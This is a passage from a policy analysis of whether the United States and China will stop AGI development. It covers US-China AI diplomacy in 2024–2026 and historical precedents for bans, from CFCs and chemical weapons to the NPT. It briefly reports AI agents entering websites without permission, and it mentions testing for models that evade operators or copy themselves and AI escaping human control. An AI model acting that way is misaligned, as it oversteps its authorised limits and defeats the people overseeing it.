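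Still, Beijing did not offer a slowdown on better terms. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down when Xi visited Washington later that month. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A country that is catching up also has less reason to stop than the leader. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) argues that China is closing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would hold it back just as its advantages start to matter.

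### Is China racing to AGI?

China specialists disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI first or mainly wants to use AI across its economy. Sheehan describes an accelerating race between two rivals to build the most powerful systems. Bill Bishop writes in Sinocism's *Xi's India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI* that leaders on both sides increasingly believe their countries are in an existential struggle, and he doesn't see how they could bridge the gap. Schaefer told CNBC in 2024 that she expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI.

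The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the race to AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy that began in Washington. According to the essay, the companies that build China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no links to the army and concentrate on civilian uses. Xue told the Sanders panel that the story of a race between the two countries is inaccurate, and that companies everywhere are competing to make useful and safe models. He advises on Chinese AI policy, so he is not neutral, but the government's published plans give him some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and it aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% use by 2030.

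DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive announced a path to superintelligence, and in September 2026 the company said it planned models with between five and ten trillion parameters. There is no sign that the Chinese government has told either company to stop pursuing these goals.

There is less evidence about military AI. At the United Nations in September, a Chinese diplomat urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race. But the draft export controls would ban the export of frontier agents used by the military, which suggests that the Commerce Ministry expects such agents to exist. This weakens the argument that advanced Chinese AI is purely civilian, though it does not show that the army is trying to build AGI. The rules on public services would not apply to a military system that was only used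 internally.

Both camps may be partly right, with the state concentrating on adoption while some Chinese companies aim for AGI. A specialist interviewed in May for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials hadn't decided what they thought of it. China's approach could also depend on the United States. The Cairo Review's essay criticizes the race story but warns that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding.

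If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely adopted, it would lose little by forbidding AGI, because it could keep the tool AI that its factories and hospitals need. That supports Tegmark's case. But a government that isn't thinking much about AGI also has little reason to forbid it, and Chinese companies could build it while officials were focused on other things.

### How much of the second link is in place

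By December 2026 China had not adopted a standard that stops AGI, but it had more of the regulatory system needed for one than the United States. Its regulator can keep a model from the public and inspect its training data. The CAC and other agencies wrote the Interim Measures themselves, so they could probably add a test for loss of control faster than Congress could pass a licensing law. So far, though, China's actions look more like the evidence against the second link, since China supports advanced AI while limiting what AI may say and do at home.

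The mandatory standard for agents could change this if it covers agents that companies use internally and requires proof that people can stop them. A general AI law could also change it. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, and three groups of legal scholars have published model laws. To count as a national AI safety standard here, such a law would have to cover training before any public release and bind the army as well as companies such as Alibaba.

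## How far have the two governments coordinated on AI?

American and Chinese officials began discussing AI before either country had the national standard that comes first in Tegmark's predicted sequence, and neither has one yet. They held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before he made his prediction, and the two presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

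| Contact | Agreement | Written text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None announced | No joint text | No formal AI dialogue under Trump until autumn 2026 |
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | A White House statement and a similar Chinese summary | No published rules for carrying it out |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will open a dialogue on AI | Beijing confirmed it publicly | Talks before the Washington summit |
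| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nearly identical paragraphs in two official lists | No published criteria for using the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions; "joint guardrails" | None | No details by the end of November |

### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva talks probably didn't cover AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Joe Biden and Xi discussed it in Lima in November 2024, the same month as Tegmark's prediction. The White House said afterwards that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over such decisions, and an official Chinese summary echoed this. Washington had spent months trying to get a reluctant Beijing to talk about nuclear arms at all, so the statement was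 an achievement. But it restricted only one use of AI, probably one that neither army wanted, and set no limit on how capable laboratories in either country could make their models.

The formal talks then seem to have lapsed. In July 2026, officials were planning a new round in September that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first under the Trump administration.

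Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This danger differs from the control problem, because an AI that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants.

Each side had an unflattering explanation of why the other was willing to talk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the diplomacy, said he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as planning to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said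 Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

Bessent's plan partly resembles the later steps of Tegmark's prediction, since the United States would write rules that then spread abroad. However, China would presumably receive those rules rather than help spread them. If Bessent is right that talks depend on an American lead, they could also end if China caught up, which is when each government would have the most reason to worry about what the other was building.

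### The incident channel

On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump wrote of AI, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent had already been discussing with Chinese officials how the two countries could warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security.

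The two governments have published matching terms for only one AI agreement of 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has almost the same wording, except that the Chinese government calls the technology AI. The agreement is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

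Neither text explains when a government should use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it also isn't clear what the governments would tell each other. Several specialists offered suggestions in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks the warning should quickly reach both presidents if either kind of incident affects nuclear command systems.

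A warning could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which may be the channel's greatest value. It would help less with AGI, because a government would send it only after something had gone wrong. If the system had escaped human control, the other government might not be able to do much about it either.

Triolo also argues that before the channel can work properly, each government needs a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then can the two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. This supports part of Tegmark's order. The United States has no such federal rule, although California requires reports to a state office and Trump's task force is considering a national requirement. So an American official might not know about an accident that the channel was set up to report.

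Xi wanted the relationship to go further, saying that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Foreign Ministry in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and perhaps two, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported. He also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

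Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

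### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent sounded more ambitious on 10 November, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest any proposal by American officials has come to the third link, which would require common tests or harmonised rules. But the exchange was only an expectation, and he warned the audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

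Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements. Coverage of the interview includes his comments on military decisions, chips and the race with China, but nothing about testing methods.

He described the military understanding in three ways that differ in scope. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version covers every decision, including a drone's choice of target. The last covers only the launch of a major operation, so a commander could approve an attack and let AI run the rest of it, which the first version would rule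 out.

No written statement shows which version the presidents agreed to. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control". He could have meant military AI, but he has used similar language about AI in general since July. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

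The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but at least each government published a version of it. The new understanding is only a remark on television until the two militaries have rules that put it into practice. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also describes two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in warfare. Congress hasn't passed either.

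Even a strict version of this promise wouldn't stop an army from building AGI, asking it for a plan and having a general sign the order. Tegmark already expects commanders to want control of their weapons, so by his reasoning the two governments give up little by making the promise.

On 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails", which could mean more if anything comes of them. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) quotes him as saying of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." Two months earlier he had claimed that he and Xi both wanted to leave AI alone, but now he said they both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He didn't say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them. A ban on AGI would probably fail his test, since much of that value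 depends on investors' hopes for more powerful AI.

The two governments may put more in writing later. According to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. They were also due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could publish the military understanding or explain the guardrails.

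### Should chips be part of the bargain?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The most advanced chip China can still buy, with a licence, is the H200. Bessent called it Nvidia's second-tier AI chip in the interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

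A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask the United States to relax some of its export controls in return for a promise on safety. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, already lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI, so Beijing treats the two subjects as connected. By agreeing to stop short of AGI, China would also give up its chance to overtake the United States, and it might want compensation for that.

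Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety testing. He argues that AI safety is a complex, changing problem that governments can solve only if they keep wanting to. He expects a government that tests its models only to obtain chips to do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

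Another reason for caution is that such a trade would be hard to reverse. The United States couldn't get its chips back if Chinese laboratories stopped their safety work a year later. But Sheehan's objection is strongest for work like testing, where quality depends on effort. It is weaker for a ban on building AGI, because a laboratory that refrains from a training run complies even if it does so reluctantly. Such a ban would be hard to verify, and giving China chips in exchange would make it harder, because China would have more computing power to hide.

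Under Tegmark's theory, neither country should need concessions from the other, since each would be stopping AGI for its own sake. If Beijing demanded chips in return for a ban, it would be treating the ban as a favour to Washington.

The Americans arguing for chip sales have mostly not asked for safety promises in return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, as did Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Bessent has taken a harder line. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that if the US sold none, China would make its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s anyway because they were trying to build their own chip industry. Permission to buy more H200s is therefore unlikely to persuade Beijing to give up much. Beijing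 might give up more for the best chips, but Trump isn't offering them.

Chip controls could, in theory, make American restraint easier. In the simple model of the race, they lower *q*, the chance that China builds AGI if the United States doesn't. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat, cutting *q* from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the highest risk of disaster at which racing is worthwhile from 66% to 23%. Amodei similarly argues that a lead over China gives democracies room to slow down.

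The administration has drawn the opposite conclusion. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said on 20 November, arguing that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Seth (2026) reported his June remarks under the headline *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Taken literally, that remark means defeat by China would be as bad as losing control of AGI, the assumption that leads the state in Katzke and Futerman's example to race.

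### "AI safety in parallel"

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel", a way for the two countries to work on safety while competing. Each country would keep developing AI and also reduce its dangers, because it considers reducing them essential to its own security whatever the other does. He expects the most important decisions to come from domestic politics and "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest", and he doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now.

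Sheehan and Tegmark both assume that the two governments will act out of self-interest. Sheehan expects this to lead them to develop advanced AI more carefully, while Tegmark expects them to stop before AGI.

In Sheehan's plan, talks would have two purposes. The first is to make the systems built in both countries safer, since a catastrophe in one could spread to the other. Officials could share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator. Researchers and former officials could discuss less sensitive matters in unofficial meetings, called Track II dialogues. Each side could teach the other something, since American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer and Chinese regulators have more practice in registering and testing AI. Sheehan thinks the United States could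 learn from how China's rules work, but he doesn't want it to copy them, as many conflict with free speech.

Sharing tests is risky because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would weigh how much safer each technique makes a model against how much more capable it makes it. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Where the details were too dangerous to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

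The second purpose is for each government to know what the other is doing about safety. Otherwise, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety in a reckless race. Sheehan thinks they can learn this without trusting each other. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. That doesn't prove the other side will use the safeguards, but together with an understanding of its interests, it helps predict what it might do.

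He treats binding agreements as a bonus. He concedes that his approach may prove insufficient if the technology develops in certain ways, and writes that the countries will then have to adapt quickly. This is the proposal's greatest weakness as an answer to Tegmark, because if AGI comes as soon as company leaders expect, there may be little time to go from exchanging tests to negotiating a ban.

Better information also reassures governments only when the facts are reassuring, and at present each government would learn that the other allows its companies to build AGI. Sharing a test could even cause alarm, because a government that explains how it checks whether a model can copy itself may reveal how close its models are to doing so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this kind of knowledge dangerous. American officials would struggle to share their test of hacking ability in any case, because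 it is classified.

Still, Sheehan's July proposal matches the diplomacy of the following months better than Tegmark's prediction does. Bessent's speech covered both exchanging testing methods and preventing misunderstandings, and it did not mention a ban. If the exchange takes place, it could also later help a regulator decide whether a system is safe.

### Is this the order Tegmark predicted?

Tegmark predicted that the two governments would discuss how to keep other countries from building AGI, and those talks haven't begun. The governments have instead discussed accidents, misuse and military decisions, subjects on which they can cooperate while both race to AGI. These discussions started before either country had a standard that stops AGI, but that is only a weak objection to the order Tegmark predicted, because they aren't the talks he meant. If the talks never go further, that will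 be evidence against the third link, whatever order the other steps come in.

Part of his sequence, with domestic standards first and international agreement second, may still hold for more modest measures. An incident channel needs domestic reporting rules, as Triolo says, and testers can't share good methods until someone in their own country has developed them. But Trump has announced guardrails with Xi while opposing binding limits on American companies. If those guardrails ever restricted development, the international agreement would have come first, and the United States would have to change its laws to match.

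In the September documents that cover the incident channel, the two governments also agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. Neither document includes a similar commitment on AGI, whether for Iran, North Korea, or the United States and China themselves.

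## Have national rules led to international bans before?

Tegmark expects national rules to lead to an international agreement on AGI because, he argues, that is how countries came to cooperate on medicines and aircraft. History partly supports his claim that national rules came first. But in both industries, countries ended up with shared standards, not a ban.

### Aircraft and medicines

In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Commerce Department began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Aircraft makers had lobbied for the law because they thought the public wouldn't fly without safety rules. In 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, to write minimum standards.

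That looks like Tegmark's order only because the United States was late. A treaty signed in Paris in 1919 already required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness, but the United States never ratified it. In the countries that did, international rules came at about the same time as the first national ones.

The Chicago Convention has held up well, largely because airlines need it. A country must accept another country's certificate if the standards behind it meet ICAO's minimum. However, a government can usually opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. The convention doesn't cover military aircraft, and the Soviet Union stayed out until 1970.

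Drug regulation followed Tegmark's order more closely. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, in response to thalidomide, it also required them to show that the drug was effective, and European countries passed similar laws in the 1960s. In 1990, regulators and drug makers from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines on testing medicines. China's regulator joined in 2017.

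Each regulator still decides for itself what to approve, so a drug can be illegal in one member country and on sale in another. Even thalidomide returned to the market in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy.

Both industries wanted common standards because they made selling abroad cheaper. A drug company, for example, saves a lot of money by running one set of trials for three markets. The same motive could help countries harmonise their rules for tool AI, but it would do little to bring about a moratorium on AGI, because under a moratorium there would be no AGI to export.

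### The ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a better precedent. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and in electronics factories. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Sweden banned CFC aerosols in January 1978, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018), and the United States banned most of them that March. Both countries acted without waiting for a treaty, and years before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. In that respect, they did what Tegmark expects governments to do about AGI.

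When the United States banned CFCs on its own, it did so only in aerosols, where they were cheap and easy to replace. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which covers the history from the side of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, reports that Johnson Wax and other consumer companies had started to drop CFC aerosols in 1975, before the government acted. The hydrocarbon propellants that replaced CFCs cost less, and later saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. The ban didn't cover refrigerators, air conditioners or electronics. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to these uses, but the proposal made little progress because new studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic.

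More than nine years then passed before a treaty set limits. Negotiations began in 1981. The United States wanted other countries to start with aerosols, which would have cost it little, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. By March 1985 they had agreed only to cooperate on research and keep talking. Meanwhile, European companies had gone on selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US ban. A leading country that stopped AGI development alone would also risk losing ground to competitors, and a lead in AGI matters much more than market share in spray-can gas.

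Two events ended the deadlock. In the spring of 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which frightened the public far more than gradual ozone loss had. The following year DuPont announced its support for international limits. It made little money on the main CFCs, and it expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. But customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them everywhere. DuPont and its allies also expected strict American regulation anyway, and DuPont preferred a weaker treaty that would bind its European rivals too.

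National law therefore helped to produce the treaty, but the threat of a new law may have mattered more than the law already in force. For the valuable uses of CFCs, national and international steps alternated. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by 1998. The United States issued rules to carry out this cut in August 1988, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In 1990 the parties agreed to stop production entirely by 2000. President George H. W. Bush then promised that the United States would stop by the end of 1995, and in November 1992 the other parties accepted almost the same date.

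### Why other countries joined

The Montreal Protocol is also the best precedent for the fourth link in Tegmark's prediction, in which the leading powers press everyone else to join. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how trade restrictions created this pressure. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its foreign supply at once, while members could phase CFCs out gradually. Members also agreed not to import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members.

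The treaty even raised the possibility of refusing goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. The members dropped this idea in 1993 because searching electronics and other goods for traces would have cost far more than it was worth. By then the threat had probably helped persuade South Korea, which joined in 1992. South Korea could soon have made all the CFCs it needed, but in 1989 it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics, much of it to markets that the treaty might close.

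The threat of penalties was not enough to bring in India and China, which would join only if they received financial help. The richer members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover the two countries. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The OECD could not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the payments, but very few developing countries had joined before the members agreed on the fund.

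Every country has now ratified the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that the ozone layer will recover in about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that the long-term recovery is still on track.

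Factories, mainly in north-eastern China, broke the Montreal Protocol by releasing large amounts of CFC-11, but these emissions had fallen significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese emissions of another major CFC have kept falling too. A legal exemption may now do more harm than these violations. The treaty doesn't count chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research warning that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

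The ozone layer can survive some violations of the CFC ban because each tonne of CFCs does only a little damage, but if Tegmark is right about AGI, one successful violation of a moratorium could cause a disaster.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. This is the clearest case of a great power unilaterally giving up a weapon out of self-interest.

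Nixon's decision gave new momentum to a treaty that Britain had proposed the year before. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their own work.

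A country's restraint at home may not reassure its rival. When Nixon closed biological weapons laboratories and destroyed the weapons, Soviet officials still thought it was a trick, even though these actions should be more convincing than a law. The United States could tolerate the mistake because it had never relied on biological weapons. A government that gave up AGI and was then deceived might lose far more.

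The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their chemical weapons without first banning them at home. On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making the weapons and to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each. The United States had started producing a new kind in 1987, the same year the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped production. The 1990 deal never entered into force, but it helped advance negotiations on a global treaty, which had been under way for about ten years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The last three steps in Tegmark's prediction happened in roughly the order he gave, but the first two did not happen.

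The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had learned from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and gave their treaty its own. Members also may not sell the more dangerous of the listed chemicals to non-members. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But international investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and North Korea never joined.

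### Climate and cloning

Climate policy is the only one of these cases in which the United States and China led together. In Beijing in November 2014, Barack Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and Xi Jinping promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement helped break a long deadlock over whether developing countries should have to limit their emissions, and nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later.

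Countries accepted the Paris Agreement quickly because it demanded so little. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States hadn't adopted strict national laws first, either. Congress hadn't passed a climate law, and Obama relied on regulations, but the Supreme Court suspended the most important of them in 2016. Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. A later president could drop the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump announced in Shenzhen just as easily, unless Congress made them law.

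Human reproductive cloning shows that national bans don't always lead to a global one. After British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries prohibited the cloning of babies. A 1998 European protocol also prohibits it, but binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty. Almost every government agreed that cloning babies should be banned, but the United States and its allies also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and other countries refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead, with 34 countries voting against it.

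The same thing could happen with AGI. Governments might all want to prohibit a machine that escapes human control but fail to agree on which research to prohibit with it. Diplomats, like Congress, would then have to deal with Ball's objection that any definition would also cover useful systems.

Still, nobody is known to have cloned a baby, so the lack of a treaty has done little visible harm. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, makes a similar point about editing genes that children inherit. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says tens of thousands of people could do this work alone, but a scientist who does it will lose funding and colleagues. That taboo did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced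 the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and was later imprisoned. There is no such taboo against building AGI, which several of the world's best-funded companies openly name as their goal.

### Four features

A ban should be easier to agree on if what is banned has a cheap substitute and little value to those who give it up. It should be easier to maintain if others can detect violations and only a few producers need monitoring. The table's judgements are rough, and it leaves out aviation and medicines, which produced no bans.

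| Case | Cheap substitute? | Low value to those who gave it up? | Detectable violations? | Few producers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes for aerosols, later for most uses | Mostly, for the producers | Yes, in the air | Yes | Global ban, mostly kept |
| Biological weapons | Yes, nuclear deterrence | Yes for Washington, no for Moscow | No | Few known programmes, but easy to hide | Global ban, broken in secret |
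| Chemical weapons | Yes, other weapons | Mostly | Partly, by inspection | Few large stockpiles, many chemical plants | Global ban, mostly kept |
| Greenhouse gases | Only partly in 2015 | No | Mostly | No | Voluntary targets |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes, other fertility treatments | Yes | Not easily | No | National bans, no global treaty |
| AGI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, for now | None so far |

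The second feature stands out, though five cases can't prove much. In all three cases that ended in a global ban, at least one leading power or producer had already decided it could do without what was being banned. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though nobody could check compliance. The ability to detect violations mattered later, when countries had to keep their commitments.

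In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposes tool AI as a substitute for AGI. He argues that it can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, and that AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond that. The history of CFCs gives him some support. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs, and customers owned over $128 billion of equipment that needed them. According to an account quoted by the OECD, the industries involved all insisted that no affordable alternative existed, but many of them switched faster and more cheaply than anyone had predicted. That is a reason to be suspicious of claims that only AGI can solve a particular problem.

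However, a new refrigerant does the same job as the old one, while tool AI can't fully replace AGI for a company that wants to automate all of its staff or a general who wants to outthink every rival. AI companies also already sell tool AI, so they would gain less than DuPont did from a ban that forces customers to switch. AGI therefore gets only half a point here.

The US government currently sees no value in an AGI moratorium, because neither Trump nor Bessent is willing to give up the American lead in AI. The costs of a ban would also fall heavily on a few rich companies, while the benefits would be spread over everybody. Maxwell and Briscoe correctly expected climate policy to be harder than ozone policy for the same reason.

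The argument for a better score is that uncontrollable AGI has no value to anyone. But leaders have to believe this, as Nixon believed his advisers about biological weapons. Bourgon thinks Trump would see things very differently if he accepted the danger, and that he might enjoy brokering an agreement with Xi to protect the world. As with the argument from self-interest, the result depends on how dangerous a few leaders think AGI is.

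AGI gets half a point for detection, which is hard to score. Training the largest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can visit, and Bourgon thinks governments could start with fairly simple methods if they wanted to. But CFC emissions leave evidence in the atmosphere, outside the factory, and AI development has no equivalent. A secret advance in software could also bring a laboratory closer to AGI without any new construction. A later section discusses how much inspectors could raise the score.

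AGI scores highest on the number of producers. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC business. Few companies train the most capable AI models, too, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. This advantage may not last. Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but China's consumption had almost doubled by 1994. Cheaper training and open-weight models could increase the number of possible AGI builders at a similar rate or faster. For now, AGI gets a full point on this feature, for a total of two out of four. Its lowest score is on the feature that matters most for reaching an agreement.

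Even modest limits on AI may need an international agreement first. Bourgon thinks both countries would benefit if neither openly released models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking, but neither has a clear reason to stop while the other continues. He suggests that they agree on when to allow such releases and that each write domestic rules to match. The American aerosol ban didn't need a prior agreement because switching was cheap whatever Europe did.

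The precedents were also slow compared with the two to five years that, according to Tegmark, AI company leaders expect AGI to take. The Montreal Protocol took effect almost 11 years after the American aerosol ban. The biological treaty took effect more than five years after Nixon's announcement, and the chemical one almost seven years after the deal between Bush and Gorbachev. The Paris Agreement took only two years, but it didn't ban anything.

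## How did the United States and the Soviet Union get other states to forgo nuclear weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 together during the Cold War, kept their own nuclear weapons, and persuaded or forced most other countries to do without them. The treaties on CFCs and on biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, required the leading powers to give up the same things as everybody else. The NPT is the nearest precedent for the fourth link in Tegmark's prediction, in which two rivals press the rest of the world to abstain. The two countries had first discussed a plan that would have bound them as well, but it failed.

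### The Baruch Plan

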